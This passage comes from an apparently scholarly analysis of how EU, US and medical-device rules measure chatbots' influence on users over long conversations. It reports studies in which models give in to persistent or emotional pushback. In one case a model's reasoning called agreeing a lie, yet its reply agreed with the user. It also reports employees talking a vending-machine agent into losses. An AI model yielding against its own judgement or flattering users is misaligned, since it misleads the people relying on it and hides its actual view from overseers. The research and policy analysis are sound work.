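A user can disturb a system without disagreeing with it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split tasks that models usually receive in one message across several. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that reads all this at once can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, then supplies the remaining facts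 one message at a time.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. Models that received the same pieces together in one message kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording wasn't the main cause. When the pieces arrived over several messages, models tended to guess at an answer before they had all the facts and then rely on the guess. This resembles the case of the woman who mentioned heartburn first and her aching jaw later, although Laban and colleagues didn't test medical conversations.

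Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each task ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. Scores in the good runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. A buyer who saw only average accuracy would miss this. Two users with the same problem could get very different help without knowing it.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and few real people reveal exactly one fact per message. But in a smaller test with two models, splitting a task into two messages was enough to cause the problem. Repeating all the earlier facts in every new message recovered only 15% to 20% of the loss.

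Newer models still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports losses for all five models it tested, from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. The older GPT-4o lost 0.193, so the improvement since then looks modest. Letting a system look up documents doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every retrieval method still left a gap on average, and results from single questions did not predict its size.

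Scores show a similar fall in medical conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 on the first to 47.3 on the third. The follow-up questions may be harder, so these figures are weaker evidence about robustness than those of Laban and colleagues, who kept the task the same.

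Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the ability but misread what the user wants, and that the breakdown lies in the interaction. A provider that offered this as a defence would come close to admitting a problem under Article 15(4), which is about errors that arise from interaction with people.

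### Giving in under pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation close to the benefits example. A language model played a user who is sincerely and stubbornly wrong. The simulated user opened with a question that rested on a false assumption or a stereotype, then objected for up to 24 more turns. For each objection, it used the tested model's last reply to choose from 24 tactics, nearly all of them fallacies. The researchers counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim as its own view. The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations of each kind that had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

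| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The opening question counts as a turn, so the five-turn figures reflect at most four objections. For each model, the figures for false assumptions also include 2 to 8 conversations in which the model didn't give the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which may have helped its score. A human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

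If a standard tested only the first five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra would get a perfect score on stereotypes, even though it gave in to a fifth of these users by turn 25. Hardly anyone argues with a benefits office for 25 turns, but someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a suspicion might. A provider can check its own records to see how long conversations last.

More knowledge would not fix most of these failures. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro disagreed for eleven turns with a user who believed that traffic lights weigh cars. On the twelfth, it described agreement as a lie in its reasoning and planned a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and left the correction out. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with models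 weakening their position, which happened in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

The user's wording also affects the result. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how eleven models responded to a single line of pushback on moral questions, compared with an identical conversation without that line. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the stated opinion and 21.7 for the mild dispute. Across the models, vulnerability to stated opinions was almost unrelated to vulnerability to plain disputes.

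This is a problem for anyone writing a test, because a provider could choose easy questions or the kind of objection its own model resists. Huang and Zhang found that a stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's own answers were divided than on questions where it always gave the same answer. Existing benchmarks mostly leave such choices unexamined. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that each fixes the number of turns and the content of the pushback and treats them as given.

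One model, Claude Opus 5, did not change its answers when challenged, even on the questions where those answers were most divided. This suggests providers can reduce yielding to a single objection, though it isn't evidence about yielding to a twentieth. Holding steady on these moral questions isn't always good, because they had no answer key and a model may have had good reason to reconsider. Huang and Zhang also tested arithmetic, which has right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the sum and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work, and a simple count of changed answers would not distinguish the two.

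### A system that persuades everyone equally

All these tests check whether the system changes, but a system can change people a great deal while remaining stable.

Suppose a campaign chatbot wins over 6 of every 100 undecided voters, whether they are trusting or suspicious and whether they chat for five minutes or fifty. A rival wins over 5 of every 100 trusting voters and 1 of every 100 suspicious ones. If performance means votes won, and a robust system's performance can vary by at most 2 points, the first chatbot is robust and the rival is not, although the rival wins fewer votes in both groups. If performance means the share of statements that are true, the test doesn't measure votes.

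Resistance to pressure can make matters worse. If a chatbot instructed to sell an investment fund keeps recommending it through five objections, it would do very well on a test that counts how often a chatbot changes its answer. But if the customer objected because he has credit card debt at 19% interest, he would be better off with a chatbot that gave in.

A provider could fix this by choosing a better measure of performance. For the health chatbot, P could be the share of users with urgent symptoms who seek care in time. A robustness test would then check that this share doesn't fall when users are frightened or argumentative, or mention the worst symptom last. That would catch failures that an average over cooperative users conceals. But the protection comes from the choice of P, because robustness only extends P to more people and longer conversations. The test would still miss any effect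 on the user that P doesn't measure.

### How narrow the Act's notion is

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, examine how the Act applies to agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They consider robustness the best suited to agents of Article 15's performance requirements, because it concerns stability under changing conditions and needs no fixed answer key. But they find that the Act frames it narrowly, as resilience to technical faults. In practice this means backups, blocking outputs when the system's confidence is low, and shutting down when something goes wrong. They conclude that the requirement largely excludes harms from extended interaction with the real world.

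In an experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version did better in the office, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. No component had broken, so a backup would not have helped.

The broad reading of Article 15(4) could cover a case like this if the system were high-risk, since ordinary people caused the bad performance through their requests. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that one might similarly stretch robustness to cover failures among several agents. Their criticism is harder to answer when the harm falls on the person talking to the system, because the system may be working as its provider intended.

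They think Article 9, on risk management, partly corrects this. It requires providers to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, but only risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A chatbot's tendency to agree with people would seem to qualify, because training affects it, but an unusual friendship between one user and one chatbot might not.

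Even the narrow notion of robustness has some use for long conversations. In Recital 75, lawmakers suggest that a system should be able to interrupt itself safely when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. A provider that had tested its benefits chatbot only in conversations of up to 25 turns could treat the 26th as outside those boundaries and pass the applicant to a member of staff. It could do the same whenever the chatbot reversed an answer without new facts. Both are fail-safe plans in a fairly ordinary sense, and a provider could adopt them without settling what "interaction" means.

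### ISO/IEC 24029 and the European robustness draft

The main international standards on the subject, the ISO/IEC 24029 series, are about neural networks, the kind of program on which chatbots run. Tamponi and colleagues described its state in November 2025:

| Part | Content | Status then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of ways to assess robustness | Adopted in Europe as a technical report |
| 2 | Formal methods, which use mathematical proof | Not adopted in Europe |
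| 3 | Deliberate attacks, and data that differ from the training data | Planned |

Part 1 divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical methods use the formula above to measure how far performance drops from an undisturbed reference, and a test with stubborn users would fit this approach easily. Formal methods are much less promising. An engineer may be able to prove that a classifier recognises a car in every picture rotated by up to five degrees, but nobody can write down every way a person might argue.

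Tamponi and colleagues criticise the series for treating neural networks alike, whatever their use, and for leaving generative systems largely uncovered. The series shows providers how to measure a drop in performance but gives them little help in deciding which disturbances matter for a chatbot. Tamponi and colleagues propose a catalogue of disturbances for each field of use and a repository of test methods that providers could add to. Persistent disagreement and facts given a few at a time would be obvious entries in a catalogue for conversational systems.

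The Commission's request allows robustness standards to cover what happens between a system and its user. As Tamponi and colleagues read it, standards should include specifications for particular uses where relevant, and otherwise at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. The natural place for such material is Part 5 of prEN 18229, the European draft on robustness, but the entries in the standards catalogues list no disturbances or test methods.

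As with accuracy metrics, the drafters may well let providers choose which disturbances to test. The company behind the benefits chatbot could then test it against spelling mistakes, find that its score drops by less than 1 point, and declare it robust without testing how it responds when a user argues with it.

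## Standards and laws that address influence on people directly

A provider might object that accuracy and robustness standards shouldn't be expected to cover persuasion over a conversation, since other rules address influence on people directly. The drafters could use the accuracy and robustness standards only to score replies and leave that persuasion to the other rules. Whether that would work depends on what each rule requires someone to examine (a single reply, a design feature or what happens to a person) and whether it requires a test before the product goes on sale.

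### A draft standard on nudging

ISO and IEC are also developing a standard specifically about influence. ISO/IEC DIS 25029 covers AI-enhanced nudging, in which an AI system shapes how choices are presented to a person. ISO's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, lists definitions, guidelines and requirements for designing responsible nudges. The draft went out for comment in the summer of 2026, and DIN ran the public enquiry in Germany from 3 July to 3 September.

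The table of contents published by DIN suggests roughly this procedure:

1. The organisation describes the system, its scope and its aims.
2. It identifies the nudges in the system and examines the layout of the choices.
3. People from several disciplines look for risks, including ones that may appear later.
4. The organisation assesses the ethical risk against a "threshold of ethical neutrality" and writes a declaration of neutrality.
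5. It monitors the nudges in use and reduces the risks it finds.

Nudges are easy to identify on a fixed screen. If an account-deletion page has a bright "Stay" button and a faint grey "Delete" link, a reviewer can spot the nudge in a minute, and every customer sees the same one. Most of the draft's illustrated use cases are screens like this, including ones for coupons, delivery costs, privacy settings, subscriptions and account deletion.

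A companion app that answers a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" serves the same purpose as the bright button. But a model writes those words during the conversation and may never repeat them, so nobody can list them in advance. The organisation could instead list types of nudge, such as guilt at the moment of leaving, and measure how often each occurs, as De Freitas and colleagues did with 1,200 farewells. The draft's headings would allow this, but none of them mentions conversations or trials with users.

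The neutrality threshold is the most promising step, though it takes up less than a page. An influence can only be neutral compared with something. Suppose a savings app lists "repay debt" above "invest", and 60 of 100 users repay. With the opposite order, 45 do. With a random order, about 52 or 53 would, so if the organisation uses that as its comparator, each fixed order shifts the result by 7.5 points. Under a limit of 5 points, both fixed orders fail and the organisation has to shuffle the list. This would test outcomes. A panel could instead judge whether the screen is neutral without involving any users, which would test a design feature.

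Declaring ethical neutrality under the standard would give a provider no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Estonian standards body's entry, EVS's *prEN ISO/IEC 25029*, lists "None" under related directives or regulations, and DIN's table of contents shows no Annex Z.

The British standards body BSI describes an earlier, more ambitious European proposal in *AI-enhanced Nudging*. It included plans for self-assessment, methods for third-party audits, monitoring after sale and criteria for the residual risk acceptable at release. Its proposers thought nudges could be too fine-grained for "hard law" to regulate easily. The project ended on 24 October 2022, according to *AI-enhanced nudging* in Genorma's standards catalogue, though the work may only have moved to the international level. The scope of the later project, given in BSI's *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging*,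 does not mention third-party audits. Without an auditor, the organisation that wrote the nudges also judges whether they are neutral.

### Quality in use

ISO/IEC 25019, an international standard from 2023, focuses on the user instead of the design. It covers quality in use, roughly how far a product meets people's needs and helps them reach beneficial outcomes in a given setting. It divides this into beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Freedom from risk covers economic and health risks, so it can include the €1,080 a year that the man with the savings loses and the heart attack that the health chatbot missed.

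Software engineers have measured for years whether people complete their tasks and how failure affects them, which weakens the argument that outcomes for users are too vague for engineers to work with. A drafter who wanted to measure task accuracy by results could use the engineers' existing terms.

But ISO/IEC 25019 is a quality model and sets no pass mark. The provider chooses the setting, the needs and the measures, and doesn't have to compare users with people who did without the product. Acceptability is also risky to reward in a chatbot, because it includes people's experience of the product and their trust in it, and flattery can raise both. Suppose a flattering chatbot scores 7 out of 10 for benefit, 5 for freedom from risk and 9 for acceptability, while a franker one scores 7, 8 and 6. Both average 7. A standard that used this model would need a separate minimum for freedom from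 risk, so that a high acceptability score could not make up for a high risk of harm.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright, and it has applied since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
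2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that he would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to him or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is the difference between Y(1) and Y(0) in legal language, so lawmakers have already accepted that an AI system's effect on a person is defined by comparison with what would have happened without it. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. That reading has to account for the word "purposefully", which a provider whose chatbot learned to flatter from user ratings would cite in court.

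Each of the cases below gets stuck on a different condition, or on more than one.

| Case | Banned technique? | Decision changed? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who invests instead of clearing his card | Doubtful, since every reply was true and kind | Yes, if he would have cleared it | Arguable, at €1,080 a year |
| Companion app that uses guilt when a user says goodbye | Probably | Yes, he stays longer | Unlikely from one evening |
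| Woman who becomes sure that her sister cheated her | Doubtful, since the chatbot only agreed with her | Only if she acts on it | Possible, if the sisters break off contact |
| Voter won over with selected true facts | Possible | Yes | Hard to show for one voter |

The effects of the evenings in the second row may accumulate. Recital 29 of the Act includes harms that build up over time. Krook accepts that the ban covers such harms but thinks it unlikely to prevent the damage from months of manipulative conversation. The main difficulty is proving that the conversations caused the harm. An authority that investigates after a user's breakdown may get the transcripts, but it has no comparable group of people who never used the app.

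Article 5(1)(b) does not require a particular technique if a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It might cover an 80-year-old widower because of his age, but loneliness by itself is not a listed vulnerability.

The ban does cover products that Article 15 does not. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, apply it to general-purpose systems and use a manipulative chatbot as an example. Providers must not sell a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. Before selling a system, they are expected to take "effective and verifiable measures", such as safe design, technical safeguards and user control. Someone must be able to check these measures, but a provider could meet that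 requirement with a list of safeguards, without measuring how the chatbot affects people.

The EU AI Act would let a provider measure persuasion over a conversation in some settings. According to the European Commission, developers may experiment before release with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product, and the Act also doesn't cover scientific research on how people respond to deceptive stimuli. This exclusion doesn't apply to trials in real-world conditions, and effects over months are hard to study anywhere else.

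The ban can't replace a test of effects, because enforcing it requires one. A provider that has never compared users with non-users can't know whether its chatbot changes their decisions, and neither can the authority. Even if perfectly enforced, the ban wouldn't cover influence that falls short of significant harm, which is probably most of the influence chatbots have on people.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

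Of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to what a conversation-level test needs. The provider must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect children or other vulnerable groups.

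The company with the benefits chatbot could set such a threshold for people who argue with it. Before testing, it might decide that at most 5 of 100 eligible applicants may leave the conversation believing that they don't qualify. If 30 did, the chatbot would fail. The test measures the outcome for each person, and because the company set the limit beforehand, it can't decide after seeing the results that 30 is acceptable.

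But it could have chosen 30 at the start. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, went out for Enquiry in May 2026. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its clauses cover how to set and update the criteria, and an annex covers the evidence for them, so a provider that chose 30 would at least have to write down why. Leaving the number open is defensible in a standard for every sector, because no single figure would suit both exam scoring and emergency calls. But it means two companies could sell equally harmful chatbots and one could pass while the other failed.

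Several of the draft's definitions would help a tester who cares about conversations:

- Foreseeable misuse can be unintentional and includes the behaviour of all relevant types of user, so people who insist, ramble or come back every night seem to count.
- Performance is the ability to achieve the intended purpose, and the provider evaluates it in the context of use.
- Testing in real-world conditions takes place outside a laboratory or simulation, and it can include usability studies with human participants.

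The definition of the state of the art is less helpful. CEN-CENELEC follow the Commission in defining it as accepted good practice, so a provider could argue that trials of persuasion are still too experimental to qualify. Article 9 permits real-world testing but doesn't require it.

The draft also limits which harms count. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property only when it can affect one of those. Even if the savings chatbot were high-risk, a loss of €1,080 a year might not be a relevant harm unless someone connected it to a right, such as consumer protection. A false belief would be even harder to include. The benefits chatbot's harm is easy to connect to a right, because the applicant loses support that the law gives her.

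Unlike the nudging draft, prEN 18228 has an Annex ZA that relates it to the Act, so it could give a presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it. It offers the strongest support for the objection that other rules can address persuasion. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and it addresses influence only if the provider thinks of influence as a hazard.

### The overseer and the person who talks

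Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Lawmakers also wanted overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. They therefore recognised that a system affects the judgement of the person who reads its output.

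Testers could measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Suppose they put 20 wrong assessments into a benefits caseworker's queue, and she corrects 5. With a second design, which asks her to write down her own view before she sees the system's, she corrects 14. Both systems have the same accuracy, but the second leaves 6 errors in place instead of 15. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require such a test. It requires a design that lets her stay aware of the bias, and an on-screen warning might be enough for that.

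Warnings may have little effect. Participants tested by Jones and colleagues largely needed to see the right answers before they distrusted a bad adviser, but a caseworker may never find out which refusals were wrong.

The bigger gap is that the overseer is usually not the person in the conversation. The benefits office appoints the caseworker, while the applicant talks with the chatbot. Someone who uses a companion app at home isn't a deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The caseworker could read the applicants' chats, but if the chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day and she spends ten seconds on each, she gets through 2,880 in eight hours, or about 3%. She would see even fewer complete conversations if she had to follow how each one developed. She would use her time better if an alert sent her every chat in which the chatbot reversed its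 answer.

### Monitoring after sale

Some effects appear only after long use, so tests before launch can't detect them. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This could be very useful for a chatbot, because the provider has the logs, knows who came back and how often, and could compare groups of users who received different versions.

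However, what a provider must monitor under Article 72 depends partly on other requirements, including those for accuracy and robustness. If the standards for these two contain only reply-level measures, a provider can monitor replies for ten years and comply. This weakens the objection that other rules make it unnecessary to stretch accuracy and robustness. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but has no matching phrase about interaction with people.

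Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health that a system directly or indirectly led to. This duty covers outcomes, but only as individual cases. Suppose 5% of a companion app's users would become depressed in a given year without the app, and 6% do with it. With 100,000 users, that is 1,000 additional cases, for a total of 6,000. No doctor could tell which of the 6,000 people would have stayed well without the app, so the provider might honestly report none of them. A comparison with similar people who don't use the app would reveal the increase. Such a comparison would fit well under the draft risk management standard's clauses on collecting, reviewing and acting on information after sale.

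### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models come closest to explicitly mentioning persuasion over a conversation. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that signatories must develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in real life.

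The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out both persuasion over several turns of conversation and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A signatory that tested its model's persuasiveness only with single messages would therefore have trouble claiming that it had assessed the risk as the code describes it.

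The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines deception to include behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others". The definition does not mention false statements, so a model that misleads people with selected truths can count as deceptive. Evaluations need internal validity, which a signatory may show with large enough samples and controls for confounding factors. They also need external validity, meaning that the results are a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, which is roughly the opposite of its meaning in the product standards. The same persuasion trial could therefore be state of the art under the Code but too immature under the standards for a product built on the model.

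Signatories must report serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days, and a death within 10 days, of learning or having reasonable grounds to suspect that their model was involved. The report must describe the chain of events and include any available information on the model's part in it. For a harmful conversation, that could mean describing the whole exchange, not only the last reply.

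The code would still do little for the widower. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Those providers assess a model's capabilities and tendencies, but a small company that builds a companion app on the model decides how needy the companion sounds. Signatories also define their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the risk has to be systemic, with effects at the scale of the EU market or society. Flattery that makes millions of people a little surer of themselves might be widespread enough to qualify, but it is hard to call it strategic if nobody planned it.

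### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

American states instead regulate the product's features. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. They must also have a protocol against content that encourages suicide, including referrals to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

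These duties are easy to check but have modest effects. A teenager who chats for two hours every evening spends 730 hours a year with the chatbot and might never see a reminder. Krook cites evidence that disclosing that a chatbot is AI can deepen people's trust in it, and a study in which some users still thought a chatbot was human after being told it wasn't. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services, but that figure could rise either because the chatbot detects distress better or because it causes more of it.

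New York's law goes much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators have little time before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, so it includes general chatbots unless an exemption applies. It bans twelve "unsafe" features unless the operator has determined that the user is an adult. Nine of the twelve describe outputs, but a checker would need different evidence for different features.

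| Feature | What someone has to examine |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings | One reply |
| Flattery, or emotional questions that go beyond what the user asked | A reply and the messages before it |
| Using health or personal details from an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago | Several sessions |
| Optimising engagement at the expense of safety guardrails | Probably the design and training as well as the replies |

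A feature counts as unsafe if it does any of these things "at any point" in an interaction, so a high average score is almost useless as a defence. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains flattery and a child receives 50 replies a day. If the faults are independent, the chatbot will have flattered about 78% of such children within 30 days (1,500 replies), even though it scores 99.9%. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

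*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum asked whether one stray reply is enough to break the law, since the law is about design features and doesn't expressly require a pattern. The forum also worries that, under the memory rule, a child who mentions a peanut allergy on Monday might get no warning when she asks about a peanut bar on Tuesday. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, objects that the law could restrict tutoring and homework tools and may violate freedom of speech.

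A state that bans a list of features, rather than measuring effects, doesn't need a control group and can act before a child comes to harm. But the list depends on evidence about which features do damage, and that evidence is thin. In the AI Security Institute's trials, people became most attached to moderately friendly models, so a law that removes the most gushing behaviour could leave a chatbot closer to the level of friendliness that produces the most attachment. New York's list also doesn't cover the selective use of facts. A chatbot could talk a 17-year-old into a bad loan without using flattery or expressing feelings or opinions. Nor does the list protect adults once the operator has checked their age. General consumer law may fill part of that gap. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October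 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

California has since enacted SB 1119, which was signed on 10 September 2026 and is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law defines "covered harm" as harm caused by a child's use of a companion chatbot, including foreseeable financial harm and severe psychological harm. From July 2027, operators must carry out a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm, describe their methods, and explain why if they relied only on public benchmarks. Independent audits begin in 2029 for the larger companies.

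SB 1119 also limits a child, by default, to chatting for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change that. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, with some leeway from age 16 if the operator has guardrails that stop its safety measures from degrading. The controls mentioned in the law include limits on "multiturn conversations". California's lawmakers thus treated long conversations as a risk in themselves, which the EU's accuracy and robustness requirements don't clearly do. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent behaviours such as excessive flattery, discouraging breaks and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

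SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of the new duties start in July, so the three-hour reminder may lapse for six months. Its assessment also doesn't require a comparator, which an operator needs to know whether a chatbot caused a harm. Operators must test, by January 2028 and every two years after that, whether representative children and parents can find and use the safety features. This is the only trial with people that the three state laws require, and it tests the settings rather than the conversation.

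## How medical device rules judge software that works through its user

Medical device makers often have to test their products on people before selling them. For a therapy chatbot, that means testing the conversation, because the product works by talking. If a company claims that its chatbot treats depression, it is claiming a benefit that comes from persuasion: the conversations change what a patient thinks about herself and what she does with her day. Fact-checking the replies would not prove that a patient's depression had lifted, so the company has to measure the effect of the whole conversation.

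Device rules also require the company to weigh that benefit against harm to the same people. A chatbot that can persuade a depressed man to leave the house may also be able to persuade him that he doesn't need his friends.

### One conversation with two labels

Medical device law in the EU, the US and the UK starts from the purpose the manufacturer states. Suppose two companies sell almost identical apps to widowers. Each app asks how the user slept, suggests a walk and remembers his wife's name. If the first company advertises its app as a treatment for depression and the second advertises its app as a friend who is always there, probably only the first app is a medical device.

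Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or alleviating a disease. As under the AI Act, advertising counts as evidence of that intention. Recital 19 excludes software for lifestyle and well-being.

American law defines a device similarly, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices. In slides from November 2025, the FDA (2025) gave three examples. An app with daily motivational tips is not a device. The agency does not enforce its requirements for an app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to patients with diagnosed anxiety, but it does regulate an app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders.

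In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. Under this guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and whether its software does more than simple tasks, such as showing fixed information. A companion app would easily meet the second condition and is excluded only because it has no stated medical purpose.

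Most mental health apps on sale are consumer wellness apps that the FDA has not reviewed, according to a background paper the agency prepared for its advisers. In November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, heard opposing views on whether such apps need more regulation. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the maker of Ash, an app for stress and relationship problems, told the committee that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and don't need prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research charity, replied in effect that wellness and medical products overlap, since a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A group for young patients wanted companion apps regulated as devices.

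A rule based on stated purpose lets a company tell in advance which law applies, and a novel doesn't become a medical device because it consoles its readers. But, as with campaign chatbots under the AI Act, the size of an app's effect on people has no bearing on how the app is classified. Even if the friendly app changed the widower's life more than the therapy app did, its seller would not have to provide clinical evidence.

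### Class and clinical evidence

In the EU, a device's class determines who checks it. Manufacturers of most class I devices declare conformity themselves, while classes IIa, IIb and III require an outside assessor, called a notified body. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class for most software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, which puts it in IIb, or death or irreversible harm, which puts it in III. All other software is in class I, except software that monitors bodily processes.

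A therapy chatbot fits this rule badly. Lawmakers seem to have had in mind software that informs a decision, such as a program that reads scans for a doctor, whereas a therapy chatbot delivers the treatment. A manufacturer could therefore argue for class I. A regulator could answer that the patient decides whether to follow each suggestion, so the chatbot's replies are information for therapeutic decisions and it belongs in at least class IIa. The closest official example is in *MDCG 2019-11*, national authorities' joint guidance on software. It puts therapy software that diagnoses a patient's depression and automatically adapts the treatment to the result in a higher class, class III, under a different rule, Rule 22.

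A device's class also determines whether the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act apply, because a device is high-risk under that Act only if it needs an outside assessment. Two chatbots that talk in much the same way could be placed in classes I and III, and only the class III chatbot would have to meet those requirements. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the device rules, including Rule 11.

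Whatever the device's class, the manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, using clinical data to show that the device delivers its claimed benefit and that any side effects are acceptable relative to that benefit. The manufacturer generally has to run its own clinical investigation for a class III device, but for lower classes it can often rely on published studies of an equivalent device. Relying on such studies is risky for chatbots, since a small difference in tone might give two chatbots different effects.

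In the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) reports that symptoms fell further among users than among people on a waiting list, and that users engaged with the chatbot a lot. The four-week treatment period was long enough to show whether users felt better, but not whether they still kept up activities such as choir practice a year later.

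High engagement is also ambiguous, because it means in a trial that patients are taking their treatment but would be a warning sign in a study of dependence. Bradley Karlin, who described insurers' views to the FDA's committee, raised the concern that generative tools may promote engagement without clinical value. A trial could distinguish adherence from dependence by recording time in the app, symptoms and time with other people, and checking whether time in the app keeps rising after symptoms have stopped improving.

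Clinical evaluation could detect dependence that develops slowly if the trial lasted long enough and researchers measured it. It is less likely to detect delusions that the software reinforces, because these are presumably rare in the general population and researchers often exclude patients with psychosis, who are most at risk.

### Hazards, usability and reports of harm

Device manufacturers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The list has to include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the manufacturer didn't intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. One example is a lonely patient talking to his therapy app until three in the morning.

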